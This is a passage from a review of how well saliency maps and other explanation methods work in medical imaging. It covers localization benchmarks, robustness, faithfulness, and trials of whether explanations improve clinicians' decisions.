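*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) added a human standard for judging saliency maps. The study tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients, on several networks, using X-rays from Stanford Hospital covering ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of three marked the same images to show how well people agree with the reference. One of the two measures was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the most representative point falls inside the reference outline.

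Grad-CAM generally located findings better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small findings and those with complex shapes. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the network was more confident.

The method's coarse grid probably contributes to its poor results on small findings. In the networks that Arun and colleagues used, the grid was 10 by 10, so each cell covered 1% of the image. If a nodule fills a quarter of one cell and the map highlights exactly that cell, the Jaccard index of the two areas is only 0.25, even though a map on this grid could hardly be more accurate.

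Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) later tested newer networks on this benchmark in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measuring hit rates on 520 of the Stanford findings. Radiologists reached 0.888, while Grad-CAM reached 0.575 on DenseNet-121 and 0.381 on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

The type of finding mattered even more. With DenseNet-121, the peak of the map fell inside the radiologist's box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), compared with 5.3% for thickening of the lining around the lungs (pleural thickening) in X-rays from Vietnam.

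An enlarged heart is also easy to hit because the heart is large and always in roughly the same place. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) therefore compares each predicted box with boxes of the same size in other positions. Any part of the score that a displaced box also achieves isn't evidence of localization. The paper applies this control to the radiologists' boxes too, since the heart's size and predictable position may account for some of the human score. *XBench* (2025) extends the Stanford comparison to seven newer models that match images with text, and *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) extends it to multimodal language models.

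### Maps at a new hospital

A map could still be useful if it showed a doctor when a prediction was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, using two networks trained on NIH X-rays. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

The researchers summarized each map by its anatomical enrichment:

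E = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If 80% of the attribution falls in a region that covers half the image, E is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1.

If saliency maps revealed errors, correct findings should have higher enrichment than false alarms. The table gives the probability, for DenseNet-121, that a randomly chosen correct finding scores higher than a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The decision margin is a simple measure of confidence, the distance between the network's output and the threshold for reporting a finding.

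| Site | Enrichment of the Grad-CAM map | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Enrichment did not help identify false alarms at the two American sites, and in Hanoi it helped less than the margin did. Keeping only the half of the Hanoi findings with the largest margins cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% when keeping the half with the highest enrichment.

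Combining enrichment with confidence didn't improve error detection either. For a detector fitted on NIH data, the results rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment at any site. In Hanoi, adding it lowered the detector's score by 0.023 for DenseNet-121. In the NIH data, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to predict more errors for such maps, but in Hanoi they were associated with fewer errors.

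These maps had passed the model randomization test. After the researchers randomized the final layer, the rank correlation with the original maps was 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the transformer. A map can therefore depend on what the network learned without showing when the network is wrong.

For networks such as DenseNet-121, this is less surprising than it sounds. The network averages each grid Aₖ over its n positions p and then computes the class score as a weighted sum:

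score = b + (1/n) · Σₚ Σₖ wₖAₖ(p)

Before its final ReLU, the Grad-CAM map equals the inner sum at each position, up to a constant factor. Averaging the map over the image therefore gives the score, apart from the constants. The map shows how the score is distributed across the image, but it isn't independent evidence of whether the score is right.

Enrichment is a crude summary, because a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as well as one that highlights the correct lung. The study rules out one automatic use of the maps, but a measure that accounts for where each disease usually appears might do better.

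### Poor image quality and deliberate changes

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) tests how much explanations change when the image changes. It tests eight explanation methods on four convolutional networks and two methods on four transformers, using skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays.

To simulate ordinary damage, the researchers reduced the images' contrast, compressed them as JPEGs or added speckle noise. To test deliberate changes, they searched for an alteration that lowered the scores of the saliency map's highest-scoring pixels without changing the predicted class. No pixel value could change by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. They ran this search on 100 images per saliency method.

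They measured similarity with SSIM, with the plain distance between the two maps, and with a new measure, ρ, meant to tolerate small shifts. To compute ρ, the software averages each map over 3 by 3 blocks of pixels, rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, and subtracts from 1 the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If each map has a single bright pixel and the two pixels are next to each other, ρ is 0.67, whereas without the averaging it would be zero. The tolerance is narrow, though, and ρ drops to zero if the pixels are three apart in an image 224 pixels wide.

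The table gives averages for the skin photographs over the four convolutional networks. The columns for ordinary damage also average over the three kinds of damage.

| Method | Deliberate, SSIM | Deliberate, ρ | Ordinary, SSIM | Ordinary, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

SmoothGrad was the most robust to deliberate changes, and Grad-CAM++ was the most robust to ordinary damage by these two measures. SmoothGrad was also the most robust to ordinary damage when measured by plain distance, but that distance tends to be larger for maps that highlight large areas, so it is a poor way to compare SmoothGrad with the Grad-CAM family.

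On ResNet50, SmoothGrad's SSIM was 0.62 after the deliberate change and after the contrast reduction, and 0.61 after compression and after speckle noise. Such different changes are unlikely to have the same effect, so SmoothGrad's own random noise may account for part of the drop in similarity, as random sampling probably did for LIME in the earlier stability tests.

The plain gradient shows how much a method's apparent robustness depends on the measure. After deliberate changes to the skin photographs, its SSIM averaged only 0.29, but its ρ was 0.67, about as high as SmoothGrad's. In their results, Repetto and colleagues list it among the four most robust methods for convolutional networks, but in their conclusion they describe it as consistently more vulnerable.

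For the transformers, AttnLRP, a version of LRP adapted to attention, was far more robust to deliberate changes than LibraGrad, a modified gradient method combined here with Grad-CAM++. The average SSIM across all three datasets was 0.85 for AttnLRP and 0.44 for LibraGrad. On damaged photographs of skin, LibraGrad had the higher ρ, but AttnLRP usually had the higher SSIM.

The results for ordinary damage need some caution because the researchers damaged every test image, and some maps probably changed because the prediction did. Compression lowered the convolutional networks' accuracy from between 0.91 and 0.93 to between 0.73 and 0.83, and speckle noise lowered it even more. Reducing the contrast hardly affected accuracy, so the contrast results are the least affected by this problem. In those results, Grad-CAM++ was quite stable, with an SSIM of 0.89 or more on three of the four networks.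 The chest X-ray results also need caution, since *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) excluded that dataset because its metrics varied too much.

SmoothGrad's good result also doesn't extend to retraining. In the tests by Arun and colleagues, its maps were the least repeatable of the eight methods, with SSIMs of 0.176 and 0.270 between two copies of the same network. A hospital that updates its model regularly might therefore choose a different method from a hospital concerned mainly with image quality.

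### Can stability stand in for clinical relevance?

Many studies of medical AI don't check whether their explanations are stable. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) found that 62 of 75 brain-imaging studies had not evaluated the robustness of their explanations. Omarov (2026), in *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, reviewed 123 studies and likewise reports that researchers often show saliency maps without testing their stability, faithfulness or clinical usefulness.

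*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, June 2026) argues that stability deserves much more weight. The study applied seven metrics to eight explanation methods, using brain MRI scans from UK Biobank and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. It then checked whether methods that scored well on a metric also did well on three clinical standards: local differences in brain tissue, known associations with the volume of brain regions, and radiologists' assessments.

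Many common metrics had almost no correlation with the clinical standards, and the choice of network often affected them more than the quality of the explanation did. Only one metric, robustness, did well throughout. In the study, robustness means the stability of explanations when the network is retrained from different random starting points. It also takes little computation and doesn't require a radiologist.

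This is evidence that unstable maps are a bad sign. If two equally accurate networks give unrelated maps of the same brain, at least one map probably doesn't match the known anatomy of the disease. But stable maps aren't necessarily a good sign, as the average mask in the chest X-ray study shows. A method that returned that mask for every patient would be perfectly repeatable and reproducible, and it would locate pneumonia better than seven of the eight real methods, but its maps would contain no information about the individual patient or the network. It would fail the randomization test, because the mask stays the same when the network's weights are randomized.

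XRAI's results suggest that a real method can have a milder form of the same fault. Stability tests can also penalize a faithful method when two brain regions shrink together, because retrained networks may rely on different regions. Caraker and colleagues proved that the same conflict between stability and faithfulness exists for feature rankings.

The clinical standards measure plausibility, not faithfulness. If every retrained network learned the same shortcut, such as a difference between two scanners, faithful maps would be stable but clinically irrelevant. The metric seems sensible for screening out methods on brain scans like these, provided that the remaining methods also pass a randomization test and a test of faithfulness. A stability score still depends on both the method and the network, as the earlier comparison of three chest X-ray networks showed.

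*Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* reports more favorable results for a method called NormGrad. It had hit rates of 0.863 and 0.778 on two datasets used to judge image quality, and its average performance hardly changed between retrained models. However, individual maps can change even when the average stays steady.

### Finding a lesion in a 3D scan

A CT or MRI scan consists of many slices, so a useful map must first highlight the right slice. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM on a standard 3D convolutional network with the attention maps of a new transformer. The transformer analyzes each slice separately and then weighs the slices against each other. Multiplying its attention to a slice by its attention to patches within that slice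 gives a 3D map.

A radiologist with five years of experience rated 50 maps per dataset for each method, without being told which method had produced them.

| Scan | Right slice, Grad-CAM | Right slice, attention | Lesion core, Grad-CAM | Lesion core, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Lung CT | 14 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
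| All | 37 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

The attention maps were much better at finding the right slice but still missed the core of the lesion in 93 of 150 cases. On knee scans, they found the right slice 47 times and the center of the tear only three times.

The study changed the network and the explanation method together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the attention maps. The transformer was also the better classifier, especially on knees, where its AUC was 0.85 compared with 0.69. A network that often misses a torn meniscus can't be expected to produce a map that points to the tear. A single radiologist rated the maps and may have recognized which kind was which, because the two look different.

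Better localization doesn't make attention a faithful explanation either. In Jain and Wallace's experiments on text, very different attention weights often gave almost the same output, and nobody ran a similar test on these scans.

### Why overlap can't settle faithfulness

A saliency map may fail to match the lesion because the explanation method is inaccurate or because the network used something else, as Saporta and colleagues acknowledge.

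Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, ran into this problem with three networks that diagnose drowning from postmortem CT scans. Four radiological technologists marked the relevant areas in 150 images, and the researchers measured how much of each saliency map fell outside those areas.

| Network | AUC | Map outside the marks | Brightest part outside the marks |
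|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.94 | 34% | 20% |
| VGG16 | 0.97 | 63% | 38% |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 0.98 | 86% | 81% |

The most accurate network's saliency maps overlapped least with the marked areas. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the networks' predictions might be unreliable, possibly because they overfitted a small dataset. But they also describe the third network's maps as coarse and large enough to cover the marked areas completely. That network may have used the right evidence even though its maps were too blurred to show it. The overlap score doesn't show which explanation is correct.

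The opposite error, in which a map matches the lesion while the network relies on something else, is more dangerous. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax and which therefore reveals the diagnosis. Much of the tube may lie outside the outline of the pneumothorax. Signs of a portable X-ray machine can also be informative, since they suggest that the patient was already in the hospital. A mark left by a particular scanner could also be informative if that scanner served a ward with sicker patients.

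Suppose that a network gives the following scores to three versions of one X-ray:

| Version | Score for pneumothorax |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 |
| Pneumothorax edited out, tube kept | 0.88 |
| Tube edited out, pneumothorax kept | 0.35 |

Removing the pneumothorax lowers the network's score by 0.04, while removing the tube lowers it by 0.57. A map that outlined the pneumothorax perfectly would still get the best possible localization score, even though the network hardly used that area. Highlighting the tube instead would be more faithful to the network, but the localization score would be close to zero.

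A map that highlights the chest tube wouldn't prove that the network relied on it either. In the earlier experiments with hospital tags, maps highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. The edited images are better evidence than either map, as long as the editing is clean. Many real X-rays have no chest tube, so an image with the tube removed can still resemble those the network has seen.

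## Whether explanations improve clinical decisions

Explanations have a clinical benefit only if they help clinicians make better decisions, but many studies measure something else, such as whether clinicians like the explanations or trust the model more. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. In 21 of them, participants only inspected or rated the explanations, so those studies can't show whether the explanations changed anyone's diagnosis.

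The table counts the studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Quality of decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 5 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The row on decisions is too favorable to explanations. One of its 23 positive results comes from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Nearly all of the gain came from the prediction, and the 0.8 points gained by adding the map were not statistically significant. The studies were also mostly small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60% of them at high risk of bias.

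Clinicians' trust in a model is a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven imaging studies. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 20 cases, and each is right in ten. If an explanation persuades the doctor to accept the model's answer in five more cases where the model is right and five more where it is wrong, trust rises but accuracy stays the same because the new errors cancel the corrections.

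*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help from a language model. When a citation supported the model's answer, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such support. But they resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time when a citation supported it, compared with 92% without such support. At those rates, supporting citations improve accuracy only if there are at least about four cases in which the model can correct a physician for every three in which it can mislead one. The study compared answers that differed in more than their citations, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

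### Ratings by pathologists and surgeons

Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, asked 15 pathologists to judge five kinds of explanation map for a model that assigns Gleason grades, which describe how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. In 44 evaluations of ten slides, the pathologists ranked Grad-CAM++ first 65.9% of the time. They gave it an average of 3.95 out of 5 when asked whether the marked areas matched the regions of interest, compared with 3.30 for plain gradient maps. In 29 of the 44 evaluations they agreed that the explanations were helpful, and in 27 that the explanations made the AI more trustworthy.

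The study did not measure whether the pathologists graded more accurately. It also could not show whether the maps exposed errors, because the researchers chose slides that the model had generally graded correctly.

Another reason for caution is that a method can be rated well even when part of its display is wrong. One of the two Grad-CAM overlays was inverted, so it highlighted the wrong areas, yet Grad-CAM still came second. The pathologists may have relied on the other overlay, which they preferred in 33 of the 44 evaluations.

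Surgeons were less enthusiastic about saliency maps. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons a still image from pituitary surgery with important structures outlined. The surgeons rated five additions to the outlines for qualities such as usefulness and detail.

| Addition to the outlines | Average rating out of 5 |
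|---|---|
| Map of the model's certainty | 4.18 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 |
| Score for similarity to the training images | 3.80 |
| Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

Khan and colleagues call the saliency map the least effective technique overall by these ratings. However, its rating was not significantly lower than that of the similar images, which came last when the surgeons ranked the five techniques. The surgeons did not rank the saliency map significantly above the outlines alone. Some objected that it emphasized obvious boundaries rather than the transitional areas where surgery is most dangerous, and that it didn't show how confident the model was.

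The surgeons' ratings are opinions about a design, since the researchers drew the displays by hand as illustrations and the surgeons made no decisions with them. The ratings therefore don't show whether a real saliency map would harm surgery or a real certainty map would make it safer.

### A randomized study with deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the decisions of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease for each patient.

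Participants reviewed the first two cases without AI, to measure their baseline accuracy. The next six cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see image explanations with the AI predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

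Baseline accuracy was 73.0% (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model hurt participants' performance far more than the standard model helped it, and explanations did not reliably protect against this harm. With the biased model, participants who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations could have done slight harm or recovered nearly two thirds of the loss. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but strictly, the study failed to show that they did. With the standard model, explanations added 1.5 points, which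 is small compared with the width of the intervals.

The researchers had made the bias easy to see. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that she and her colleagues had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions. Most of the harm came from lower specificity, meaning participants more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

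This result shows that a faithful explanation is not necessarily clinically useful. An explanation can correctly show that a model relies on the wrong part of an image, and the person reading it may still accept the prediction. A method could therefore pass every technical test in the earlier sections without improving clinical decisions.

The study used a web survey, so participants could not examine a patient or consult colleagues. They were younger than average, and radiologists or people with more knowledge of AI might have understood the maps better. But the participants' failure to recognize the warning still matters, because general hospital clinicians are among the likely users of such a system.

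### Studies in which explanations helped

Some studies have found that clinicians make better decisions with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images as melanoma or a harmless mole. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with plain predictions and 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The explanations were more specific than an ordinary saliency map because the model, which had learned from dermatologists' annotations, named a recognized feature of melanoma or moles and marked where it appeared.

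The gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant but amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. The dermatologists also saw the same images twice, first with the plain predictions, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. A control group that saw plain predictions both times would have shown how much.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group had no help, and the other three each saw a different form of output from GPT-4, now an old language model: a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 points higher than those without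 help (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

Part of the step-by-step format's advantage may come from better advice rather than better explanation. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when asked to reason step by step and 75% when it gave a diagnosis alone. When the researchers kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or wrong, participants' accuracy was 94.0% with the step-by-step explanation and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the explanation had no significant effect. However, this restriction removes many of the cases in which help could make a difference, and the step-by-step format still did better in another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

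Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explained reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't clearly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when the model gave a step-by-step explanation, and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time when it gave only the diagnosis. They did much worse with a list of five suggestions, following a wrong first suggestion in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases.

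The benefit of explanations may also depend on when clinicians see them. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. When the professionals used the AI to check their finished work, transparent help improved their detection of individual events by about 30% over unexplained help. This approach also took longer, and most participants preferred to have help from the start. The system displayed confidence scores as well as DeepLIFT attributions, so the attributions may not have caused the improvement, and eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect well.

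### What larger studies and real use add

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed only studies with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of these measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. This is a much weaker record than the 23 positive results out of 34 in the review by Ud Din and colleagues. The minimum sample size probably accounts for some of the difference. Some studies in the other review also compared AI with explanations to no AI at all, which may have contributed to the difference because any benefit from the prediction was counted as a benefit of the explanation.

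Evidence from real clinical work is even scarcer. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical information. The researchers designed the maps by hand, so the experiment tested the heat map format rather than a particular explanation method.

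Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that use examples or medical concepts, because these require clinicians to compare alternatives. In one study, showing 16 readers similar cases raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But the review's strongest evidence for examples comes from a study of 118 non-experts, which measured outcomes such as understanding, trust and satisfaction. The neurosurgeons' low ranking of similar images also suggests that examples may not suit every task.

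A physician's experience may also affect how much explanations help. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that correct advice benefits physicians who don't specialize in the task. But Chanda and colleagues found no relationship between dermatologists' experience and how much they gained from explanations.

Few of these studies show whether the content of an explanation matters or only its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used a design that could separate the two. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the features and their contributions to create faulty explanations, then showed these to physicians without telling them about the change. If physicians respond to faulty and correct explanations in the same way, the content makes no difference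 to them. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, but larger trials could include the same control.

### The dispute over explanations in medicine

According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that common explanation methods may not help clinicians assess individual decisions and should not replace rigorous validation. Validation tests a model's predictions on suitable patients, ideally at several hospitals, and can show how often the model is wrong without explaining any single prediction. A saliency map for one patient can't show that error rate, and the failures of saliency maps on medical images give good reason to doubt that it reliably shows why the model made its prediction.

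*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further, arguing that checking a model's outputs is a more reliable way to make AI trustworthy than explaining them. It cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy that Jabbour and colleagues measured with biased predictions and explanations. That figure is misleading on its own, because accuracy fell by 11.3 points when biased predictions were shown without explanations. The explanations failed to prevent the harm that the biased predictions caused.

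Defenders of explanations make several different arguments, and the evidence for them varies:

- **Detecting errors.** In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, one type of explanation let radiologists catch local errors by checking individual lesions. It did not let them assess how the system had reached the overall stage. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, also describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Error detection is therefore possible, but the trial with biased models shows that clinicians can miss even an obvious warning.
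- **Giving patients reasons.** *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanations help clinicians discuss results with patients, and that they matter most where further tests are hard to get. The need is real, but those are also the places where a clinician has the least chance of discovering that an explanation is wrong. A patient who has a right to reasons has a right to true ones, so an unfaithful map can't satisfy it.
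- **Applying the same standard to people.** *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* argues that AI should meet the standard of explanation expected of human reasoning, with more demanding requirements for riskier uses. This is a fair objection to asking for a complete mathematical account. But a fluent medical narrative can meet that standard in appearance without describing what the model computed.

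Clinicians disagree about how important explanations are. In the focus groups reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, some participants said they base their decisions on information they can explain and take responsibility for the outcome. Others replied that clinical decisions made without AI are not always fully explainable either, and that a very accurate system might sometimes be preferable even if nobody can explain it.

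Both sides can be right about different uses. Validation is better evidence than an explanation for deciding whether to use a model, but it doesn't show why the model fails on some patients. An explanation may give the developer a useful clue.

### What regulation asks for

Regulators have encouraged explanations despite this mixed evidence. Jabbour and colleagues did their study after regulatory guidance called for explanations to reduce the harm from model errors. Manz and colleagues write that the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires assistance systems to explain transparently why they propose a procedure. They mention this only in passing and cite the regulation as a whole, so their remark is weak evidence that the regulation imposes this specific duty.

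A requirement to provide an explanation would not, by itself, require anyone to test it. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a minimum set of evidence for such testing, as a research recommendation rather than an account of what the law requires. The set includes sanity checks, measures of faithfulness such as deletion or ROAR, stability tests, checks against medical concepts, and prospective studies showing that people make better decisions without accepting the AI's errors uncritically.

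### Which clinical uses have the best support

The evidence for using explanations is strongest for finding faults during development. For example, Grad-CAM maps revealed gender bias in the doctor and nurse classifier. A developer can examine many maps, form a suspicion and test it by changing the images and running the model again, so the maps only have to suggest a useful experiment. They can't show that a model is free of faults, however, because the experiments with hidden spurious cues showed that maps can miss a shortcut nobody suspects.

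Evidence is mixed on whether directing clinicians' attention to a region improves their decisions. Clinicians can check a highlighted lesion, and the studies of skin images and sleep recordings suggest that well-designed displays of this kind can improve performance. But the emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses, and Grad-CAM often misses small findings. Any such display still needs a trial that compares it with the prediction alone and includes cases where the model is wrong.

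Using an explanation to justify a decision about one patient is the use with the weakest support. The explanation must be faithful for that patient, and the clinician must be able to recognize when it gives a bad reason. Good average scores don't establish that an explanation is faithful for a particular patient, and Jabbour and colleagues found no reliable sign that clinicians can recognize bad reasons. A doctor who has to defend a diagnosis can instead point to the patient's symptoms and test results, and to the model's record on similar patients.
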